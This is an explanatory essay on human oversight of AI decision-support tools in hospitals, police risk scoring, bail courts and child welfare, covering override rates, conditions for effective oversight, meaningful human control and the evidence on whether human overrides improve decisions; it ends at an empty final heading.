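# AI decision support in critical services: can human override, the right to refuse and democratic control survive?

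## What is a real choice when most people follow the system?

Decision support systems are computer programs that give a recommendation, score or classification to a person who formally makes the decision. Hospitals use them to read scans and propose treatments, insurers and welfare agencies to assess claims, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some run on a few fixed rules and others on large machine-learning models. If doctors, caseworkers and judges accept most of what the systems recommend, it is fair to ask whether their formal authority to decide still has value, for them and for the people whose cases they handle.

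A hypothetical patient, aged 78, has an irregular heartbeat that raises his risk of a stroke. The hospital's software reads his record and recommends a blood thinner, which lowers that risk but makes serious bleeding more likely. His doctor can accept the recommendation or order something else, and the patient can refuse. He has fallen twice this winter, but nobody has entered the falls in his record.

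The software in this case is decision support, because nothing happens until the doctor acts. If the hospital let it send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, and nobody could stop or change them before they took effect, each prescription would be an automated decision. A doctor who doesn't follow a recommendation overrides it, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that professionals override.

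Refusal belongs to the patient, so a hospital could give its doctors complete freedom to override the system and still offer patients no way to refuse it. Refusing the system is easy to confuse with the older right to decline treatment. A patient who refuses the system asks his doctor to work out his treatment without it. If he only declines the tablets, the software has still shaped what she offered him and will shape what she offers next. Claimants and defendants need to be able to refuse the system more than patients do, because they cannot decline a benefit cut or a prison sentence. Refusal depends on a human channel, meaning staff and procedures that can decide a case without the system, and the law guarantees one only in some places and for some decisions.

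The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, argued in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that decision support becomes equivalent to automated decision-making when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Ben Wagner had earlier called this "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 began using a tool to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. That alone does not prove they deferred to it, because they may have considered each suspect and agreed.

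### High agreement and free choice

Suppose the software recommends blood thinners for 1,000 patients and is wrong about 30 of them. A doctor who examines every case and catches every error overrides 3 per cent of the recommendations. A colleague who overrides 30 at random has the same override rate but can expect to catch only about one error. If a better version of the software is wrong about only three patients, the careful doctor's rate falls to 0.3 per cent. That is close to the rate of someone who accepts every recommendation, though she is as free to override the software as she was before.

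Whether a doctor is making a real choice depends on what she would have done with a different recommendation or a different patient, and an override rate does not record that. She can agree with the system most of the time and still choose freely if she could have departed from its recommendation, knew enough to see when she should, and could bear the consequences of doing so.

Whether a person can depart from the system's recommendation depends on more than a button on a screen. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use the word "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the system, such as pressing a broken stop button or giving input that the workplace ignores by default. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for fun.

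A doctor who has to write a justification for every override, in a clinic that allows ten minutes per patient, has a real option but a strong reason not to use it. The EDPS adds that operators may hold back for fear of the consequences, particularly if the recommendation later turns out to have been correct. A choice can be real even if overriding takes some effort, and asking for a reason seems fair enough. But where accepting takes no effort and overriding takes an hour or leads to a reprimand, the agreement rate partly reflects the burden of disagreeing.

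### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues base their definition of effective oversight on its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. They say a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The doctor has it if her order replaces the software's and reaches the pharmacy, but not if the ordering screen restores the default overnight. Expertise does not make up for a lack of causal power. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. According to the EDPS, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's External Advisory Group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

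Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and what would reduce it. The doctor needs to know that the model uses only the patient's record, that the record omits the falls, and that a fall is more dangerous for someone on blood thinners, but she doesn't need to understand how the model works internally. Sterz and colleagues point out that the order of events also matters. A person who sees the machine's answer first tends to notice the evidence that fits it, so a doctor who reads "recommend blood thinner" before she meets the patient may never ask about falls.

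Power and knowledge may also depend on each other. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are self-reports, so they do not show that the overseers knew less. Still, a doctor who believes her input changes nothing has little reason to look for the falls.

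Self-control, in this account, means that the person can choose any of the options open to her and follow through. Lack of sleep or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, however conscientious she is, and the oversight becomes ineffective. The doctor might face the same problem when she reviews the fortieth sound recommendation at the end of a night shift. Such conditions favour automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

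An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly, which here means reducing risk to the patient while giving due weight to his other interests. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software and marks down the applicants of colour it ranked highly has power, knowledge and self-control but uses them to do harm, so the freedom to override is not good in itself. More ordinary failures come from conflicting roles. If the hospital judges the doctor by how many patients she sees, her interest in finishing on time competes with the purpose of her checks.

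Dull work can also wear down good intentions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Four workshops are weak evidence of how common that reaction is, and grading is not medicine, but staff in a busy clinic have similarly little time for each case.

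The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, if the doctor could not change the order, or had no way to learn about the falls, she was not morally responsible for the bleed that followed, even if hospital policy gives the clinician the final decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

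All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. A hospital manager could accept their account and still not know whether ten minutes per patient is enough. Gaube and colleagues offer a more practical standard, judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also divide the work among several people. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, radiologists review individual findings, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for a decline in the software's performance over time. This division makes sense for the man with the irregular heartbeat, because his doctor may notice that his record omits two falls, but someone has to review hundreds of records to discover that the hospital hardly ever enters falls at all.

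The account concerns overseers, but much of it also applies to a patient who wants to refuse. He needs a human channel that works. He also needs to know that software played a part, and the EDPS notes that people are not always aware of this. Illness and fear may weaken his self-control. But the requirement of fitting intentions applies only to the doctor, because she holds her power to override for the patient's sake and can misuse it. The patient may refuse for reasons that nobody else finds good.

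### Tracking and tracing

An attentive doctor is one part of a larger arrangement that includes the software, the people who built it and the managers who bought it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two necessary conditions for humans to control such an arrangement. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but intended the account to cover any activity that puts life and basic rights at stake, including healthcare. Having a human "in the loop" is not enough to meet these conditions, because that person may lack information or options, or may influence only the least important parts of the process.

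Their tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false, and would have believed it had it been true. Applied to the facts of the clinical case, this gives two conditionals:

- If the blood thinner were wrong for this man, the doctor and the software together would not end up prescribing it.
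- If it were right for him, they would.

The outcome should also be able to change with the patient's relevant reasons, such as caring more about avoiding a bleed than a stroke. The software alone fails the first requirement, because it would recommend the drug however often he fell. The arrangement as a whole can still meet it if the doctor asks about falls and acts on the answer.

A system can produce good results while relying on the wrong feature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that successfully distinguished wolves from huskies. When someone examined how it worked, it turned out to be detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Treatment software could likewise match expert opinion for years by relying on some feature of the record that usually accompanies the right answer, then fail on a patient who doesn't fit that pattern.

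The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the condition, even though none meant any harm. The same could happen in a hospital if the supplier's engineers know that the software ignores falls and expect doctors to allow for it, while the doctors know that they answer for the prescription but assume that the software accounts for everything.

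People can also be responsible for what they did or failed to do earlier. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand whether the cockpit will let him act as he should in an emergency, and designers should make that check possible. Similarly, a medical director who buys software without asking what it leaves out may be more to blame for a patient's bleed than the doctor who had ten minutes to decide.

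A system can meet the two conditions and may still leave the patient without a say. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but these may be the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator's. They also state that a system can be under meaningful human control and pursue bad goals. Software that follows a hospital board's wish to cut costs could therefore be under meaningful human control while doctor and patient have no say, provided a board member fully understands it and accepts the blame. One can object that the patient's reasons are obviously among the relevant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave room for that objection, but they treat it as a dispute about norms, which the concept of control cannot settle.

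### Authoritarian drift

The clinical question becomes a political one when real control is held by only a few people. Authoritarian drift is a gradual shift of power to those who control a system, while others lose the means to question, refuse or reverse its decisions. The term applies to a society when this shift extends across many of the institutions people depend on, not to a single hospital with compliant doctors.

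Paternalism is deciding for people for their supposed good. A hospital would be paternalistic if it gave the man his blood thinner over his objections to prevent a stroke. But if it did so openly, under a policy that the courts or a new board could overturn, no drift would have taken place. Drift concerns where power ends up, whatever the motive, and it can begin with good intentions or a wish to save money.

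Ordinary bureaucratic rigidity is also different. A clerk who rejects a claim because a form arrived a day late is applying a rule that also binds the clerk, that claimants can read, and that a legislature can amend. The result may be cruel, but nobody has gained power from it. Rigidity becomes drift when the people who control the system can change the rule as they please and those below them can neither see nor contest it.

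The EDPS describes part of this pattern when it writes that an imbalance of power can arise between people who do not know that a system is deciding about them and those who design, deploy or control it. It also warns more generally of harm to democratic processes. This is a milder claim than authoritarian drift. An imbalance can persist for decades in a country that still holds free elections, and calling it authoritarian requires evidence that the means of correcting it are disappearing.

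### The Tool AI scenario

Some people working on AI policy hope that societies can have very powerful AI systems and keep human judgement in place. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers describe such a future in the Tool AI scenario of *AI Pathways* (2025), written for Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technology. In the scenario, which looks ahead to 2035, advanced, controllable systems, often narrow in scope, "speed progress without replacing human judgment". The idea is that such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a still hypothetical AI able to do most of what humans can, without the dangers of building it. The page for an interview with Erkers, Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025), describes Tool AI as giving priority to human oversight and democratic control. Foresight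 Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenario as material for critique, "not predictions or endorsements".

Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the scenario, defines Tool AI in *Keep The Future Human* as a controllable tool for human use, not an uncontrollable rival or replacement. He sorts systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are, and counts those that are capable but narrow and very controllable among the least problematic. The treatment software at the man's bedside fits that description because it does one thing and waits for the doctor. Yet everything that could go wrong in the man's case can go wrong with such a tool, because limiting what software does by itself secures at most the first of the four conditions, causal power. The other three, the doctor's knowledge, alertness and motives, depend on her training and her working day.

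Making a tool controllable also leaves open the question of who controls it. Aguirre lists the concentration of power as a real concern and asks whether societies can reduce it without undermining safety and security. The arrangement may also not last. In the discussion below Foresight Institute's launch post, one of the people behind the project wrote that those consulted had seen Tool AI as a great solution but mostly an interim one, which would keep open the option of developing AGI later, when societies were better prepared.

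## How often do professionals depart from the recommendation?

Published override rates range from about 3 per cent, for radiologists checking scans for blood clots, to more than 90 per cent, for doctors who receive drug warnings. Part of that gap comes from how institutions count overrides. A rate depends on who may depart from the recommendation, in which direction, and when the departure is recorded.

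### Police and prison scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for abusing his partner or former partner will do so again. It dates from 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. An officer fills in a form about the case, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level. The level determines the woman's protection, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button.

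Officers keep the automatic level in about 95 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the figure to a 2014 study. The figure also appears in Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, and officials gave it to the New York Times for an investigation reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). All three could go back to the one study, so the figure may be less well supported than it looks.

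Officers can raise the level but not lower it. The other 5 per cent are therefore cases in which an officer thought the level too low and raised it. The figure doesn't include officers who thought the level too high, because they had no way to change it. When it comes to lowering the level, VioGén is close to an automated decision. Martínez Garay (2025) explains in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that the system tolerates many false alarms so as not to leave a woman at risk without protection.

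Officers also influence the level through their answers. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay that nearly every item on the form calls for judgement, for example about whether a man's jealousy is excessive. Under the current rules, officers may complete the form as often as necessary within 72 hours, which helps them replace "don't know" answers with facts. An officer could also use the extra attempts to get a preferred score, and the statistics would not count this as an override.

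Those rules come from Spain's Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025 and introduced a new platform, VioGén-2. The instruction abolished the lowest level, "no appreciable risk", and left four: low, medium, high and extreme. The ministry conceded that the old label was a poor fit for cases in which serious assaults followed. Eticas had found that 45 per cent of cases received that label, so the change affects a large share of assessments. Officers may still raise the level but not lower it, based on signs that the form does not cover. The 95 per cent figure predates the revision, and officers may respond differently now that "no appreciable risk" is no longer a possible result.

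High acceptance could mean that the scores are usually right. Martínez Garay describes a 2016 study of 407 cases in which VioGén rated 211 women at no appreciable risk, and only three of them reported a new offence within three months. An officer who accepted all of those ratings would rarely have been wrong by that measure. But three months is a short time, and The Star cites an Interior Ministry figure that about 8 per cent of women at this level have reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, The New York Times found that 55 had scores of negligible or low risk. Killings are so rare among the hundreds of thousands of cases that officers could miss every one with little effect on the acceptance rate.

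Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, which rates a prisoner's risk of violent reoffending, self-harm and three other outcomes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, staff interview prisoners every six months and enter their findings into a statistical model, which returns a low, medium or high risk. About 100 of the 750 people who work with the tool each day are "validators", who decide whether the risk level fits the information. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated that validators agree with the tool in 95 per cent of cases or more, but the period this covers is not stated.

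The validators' 95 per cent figure also covers only one stage of the process and does not measure how often anyone questions the rating later. A judge considering parole typically receives a report containing RisCanvi's conclusions (Euronews, 2024) and could disagree with a level that the validator confirmed. Martínez Garay found that prosecutors tend to give great weight to medium and high ratings, although the tool is much better at identifying people who will not reoffend violently than people who will.

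### Two trials of the same pretrial score

Judges in Kentucky and many other parts of the United States see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant awaiting trial. They would make many of the recommended decisions even if they never saw the recommendations. To find out how many, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without the score.

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, departed from recommendations based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

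In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the PSA for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose which cases came with a score. The published analysis covers 1,891 cases from the first year, one for each person arrested.

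When judges saw the PSA score, they departed from its recommendation in 232 of 948 cases (24.5 per cent), according to the counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* When they did not see it, their decisions differed from the recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30.1 per cent). Most of the agreement was therefore not due to seeing the score, which raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, from about 70 to 75 per cent, with a standard error of 2.0 points.

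Judges also granted 705 signature bonds in each group. The score may have changed who received one, but it hardly changed how many people did, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, treats the trial as a null result and finds no sign in the wider evidence that judges rely too much on such tools. It reports that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time, but that figure is for the group in which judges did not see it.

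Judges in Utah who saw the same tool's score departed from its recommendation about half the time, twice as often as judges in Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, in which judges worked from paper files and held no hearing. When judges saw the score, they imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46.1 per cent of all cases, and ordered release against a recommendation of cash bail in about 5 per cent. When they did not see it, they were harsher than the recommendation in 52.7 per cent of cases.

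When judges departed from the recommendation, they were mostly more lenient in Wisconsin and mostly harsher in Utah. Showing judges the score still moved their decisions about six percentage points closer to it in both states. The override rates seem to reflect how much local judges and formulas already differed on bail, so they are a poor guide to the PSA's influence.

### Medication alerts

Prescribing software in hospitals warns doctors when an order might conflict with an allergy or another drug, or when the dose might be unsafe. The doctor decides before the warning appears, so she overrides it by keeping her original order. A Spanish police officer, by contrast, has to change the level the computer assigned to override it. This difference could explain some of the gap between the two override rates.

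*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2 per cent of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020. They most often gave the reason "Will Monitor as Recommended", for 33 per cent of overrides, and for another 27.1 per cent they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Doctors therefore said they were taking the advice in well over half of the overrides, though some may simply have picked the reason that closed the window fastest.

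Doctors are right to dismiss many alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked the records behind 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3 per cent) clinically relevant. The study focused on drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share is probably higher among alerts in general. A doctor with perfect judgement would have dismissed almost 93 per cent of the sample. A doctor with alert fatigue, who had stopped reading alerts because there were so many, would have dismissed all of them. The two override rates would be similar, even though the second doctor would have missed all 28 relevant alerts.

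*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant warnings had already been screened out. Doctors and other prescribers still overrode about 60 per cent of 24,849 drug interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. The researchers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode most often, and judged 68.2 per cent appropriate. The remaining 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

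*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues against routinely treating overrides as system failures, because a clinician who weighs a recommendation and chooses something else reveals an expert preference that developers can use to train better software. This is convincing when the clinician did weigh the recommendation. But an override clicked by reflex looks the same in the data, and software trained on such overrides might stop giving the few warnings that matter.

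### Clinical AI in recent use

Clinicians override newer tools that read images or review a whole consultation less often than they override drug alerts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers a large American health system that introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Eight sites adopted the software between August 2019 and July 2022, and the data run to August 2024. The software marks each scan as showing a clot or not, the radiologist writes the diagnosis, and the study counts a disagreement whenever the two differ.

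Radiologists and the software differed in 3.3 per cent of scans. But the software found no clot in about nine scans out of ten, and radiologists nearly always agreed. When it flagged a clot, they rejected the finding 15.9 per cent of the time. A radiologist who accepted every all-clear and rejected half of the flagged clots would have an overall override rate of about 5 per cent. Radiologists probably reached some of the same conclusions independently, because the alerts almost always arrived after they had opened the scan.

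Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots flagged by the software in the first year and 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned that the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it, and the study does not show which. Rejection rates do not always fall with time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from Virginia in which the influence of sentencing recommendations weakened over the years.

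Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the software's key image before signing the report. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91 per cent of the flagged clots. Agreement was 81 per cent both among those who rarely did it (8 per cent of alerts) and among those who did it most (45 per cent). The researchers suggest that the first of these two groups was bypassing the software and the second was vetting it. The two groups worked quite differently despite having the same override rate, although cursor movements are a crude measure of attention.

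A tool can also change decisions before it makes a recommendation that someone could override. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool called AI Consult, which marks aspects of a patient's visit green, yellow or red. The share of visits that began with a red mark fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who received the advice, and stayed between 45 and 50 per cent among those who did not. The first group had apparently learned to avoid what triggered the warnings.

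The study also counted visits that ended with a red mark still in place, which is roughly an override rate for the most serious alerts. Among the clinicians who left the fewest red marks, at the tenth percentile, the rate fell from 20 per cent to zero. Among those who left the most, it rose again towards the end. The study suggests that this second group may have been generally disengaged and, if so, they were exercising the least judgement despite having the highest override rates.

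### What else has to be measured

A little algebra shows why the rate cannot settle the matter. Suppose a share *e* of a system's recommendations is wrong. A professional overrides a share *h* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. Then:

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the blood-thinner example, the careful doctor and the colleague who overrode at random had the same override rate, although the doctor had *h* = 1 and *f* = 0 and the colleague had 0.03 for each. High rates are just as ambiguous. A doctor who dismisses 90 per cent of warnings may be rejecting only useless ones, or she may also be dismissing nine out of ten of the useful ones.

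These cases differ in *h* and *f*. To estimate them, independent experts have to judge a random sample of cases without knowing what the system recommended or what the professional did. The sample must include accepted recommendations, because a review of overrides alone, like the one in the Harvard-linked practices, cannot find wrong recommendations that a doctor accepted. Even this is difficult for risk scores. If police protect a woman whom VioGén rates at high risk and nothing happens to her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Courts have a similar problem with defendants they detain, because nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released.

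It also helps to know how often professionals would have agreed with the recommendation without seeing it. A court or hospital can measure this by withholding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did, or by asking professionals to record their own view first. Any additional agreement when they see the recommendation shows how much it influences them.

The remaining figures are easier to collect. Institutions can break the override rate down by type of recommendation, by direction and by person, and follow each over time. In the radiology study, the median radiologist's rejection rate for flagged clots fell from about 20 per cent to zero, while the most sceptical radiologists were still rejecting about half of them in the fifth year. Institutions can also log how long people spend on a case and whether they open the evidence behind a recommendation. These logs can help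 identify where nobody is checking, though spending a long time on a case doesn't prove that someone has thought about it.

These figures all describe people working within a system that someone else chose to use. They do not cover decisions to drop a system altogether, as when Poland abolished its profiling of unemployed people.

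## Does human override make decisions better or worse?

Hospitals and courts usually leave the final decision to a person because they expect that person to catch the AI system's mistakes. But a doctor can also override a correct recommendation, so whether her patients are better off depends on how often she fixes an error and how often she introduces one.

### The case against override

In August 2026, four authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI working alone may soon give better care than doctors who use AI. The first author, Ezekiel Emanuel, is a bioethicist and former White House adviser on health policy. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists five cognitive tasks at which the four believe large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) already outperform doctors: gathering information from patients, diagnosing,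 choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

Two of the four could profit if regulators let AI treat patients without a doctor. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Their financial interest is a good reason to look closely at the studies they cite.

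Most of those studies compare doctors and AI on set cases. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9 per cent of the 302 they reviewed. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors and spent 19.1 per cent less per case, but the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Google's AMIE system interviewed actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. Physician judges rated it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for doctors, who had to work by text chat. In another cited study, a trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under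 standard care.

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the case for AI outperforming doctors "remains unproven" without studies of real-world medicine, according to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. Those who made that case concede that they need more such studies. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer, stronger models have since replaced the ones behind their own figures too, which probably helps their case. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that leading models now outscore most doctors on structured clinical tests.

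Showing that AI beats doctors isn't enough, however, because the argument against override depends on AI also beating doctors who have its help. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists three randomised studies that measured all three:

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
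| Treatment and management, five written cases (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top ten, 302 published cases (PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In every study, doctors did better with AI than without it, but the AI alone scored higher than doctors using it. That gap was 16 percentage points in the first study and less than one in the second, so the loss from involving a doctor varies. The scores don't show why the doctors fell short. Some may have rejected good advice, and others may never have asked the AI the question that would have produced it.

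Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler put more weight on a study of 461 real patient visits. They describe it in a reply to a critic, the physician Robert Wachter, which appears in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. An AI system first questioned each patient in a structured online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made her own. The AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1 per cent of cases and the doctors' in 67.1 per cent, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). This is closer to real override than the written cases are, although the doctors may not always have read the AI's recommendations.

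Wachter agreed that AI often does better than doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, but doubted that it could get those facts from patients. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately from lay people's descriptions of a case than from a clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the lay people were relaying someone else's symptoms, and that one of them turned "the worst headache of their life" into a "bad headache". A patient who had that headache would probably have said how severe it was. The 461 visits support them on this point, since the AI gathered its information from the patients themselves.

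### What the pooled experiments found

The argument also rests on an older meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predates today's language models. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding AI improved results when people were better at the task, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, human review will do more harm as the systems improve.

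The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools 420 papers and finds that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

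The first result is encouraging for a hospital that would otherwise rely on unaided doctors. The second matters to a hospital that could let the AI act alone, but it sets a demanding standard, because the hospital would have to know beforehand whether its doctors or the AI were better at the task. Results varied widely between experiments. People and AI did better together when they divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation and may reflect other features of those experiments.

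Emanuel and his co-authors also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. This suggests that the doctors added nothing, which is a weaker finding than that they made results worse.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

The clearest evidence that professionals make a system's decisions worse comes from bail cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 of them, heard by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release a defendant and 54 per cent of those to detain one, or 18 per cent overall.

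The researchers asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge, starting with those at lowest risk. They could not simply count each judge's mistakes, because detained defendants have no outcome to check and a strict judge would look accurate just for releasing few people. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, they relied on the court's roughly random assignment of judges to cases. Some judges released nearly everyone with a given score, and the later conduct of those defendants indicates how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

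The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges would have done better by flipping a coin to decide whom to release against the algorithm's advice.

Better and worse judges overrode about equally often and for similar kinds of defendants, so a court could not have told them apart by their override rates. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk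 defendants, but their decisions did not become detectably more accurate.

A court would struggle to identify the best judges, which it would need to do for the obvious remedy of letting only them override. The best judges had about as much experience as their colleagues, though fewer had worked in law enforcement, and the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably.

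These judges may also have had unusually little to add. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A doctor who examines a patient has more chance to learn something that the software doesn't have in its data.

### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will later have to leave home or be the subject of another call. If the score for leaving home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

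The county later discovered that a fault had made database queries return zeros, so some scores used wrong data and could leave out parts of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent about 30 per cent of cases for investigation if the score was correct or too high, but almost 60 per cent if it was too low. Social workers who then visited the families whose scores were too low offered services to more than half of them, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range, which suggests that the screeners had noticed real problems. Screeners were also less likely to act on mistaken flags. They sent for investigation 57 per cent of the cases that the tool had wrongly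 flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close, compared with 66 per cent of all cases with that flag.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers heard the call, could open the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, so the workers had no summary to rely on instead of the original records.

The study does not show that the workers were better than a properly functioning tool. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have calculated, and most of the differences were small. Workers still investigated more than half of the cases flagged by mistake, and except at the highest scores, they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

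### The break-even rule

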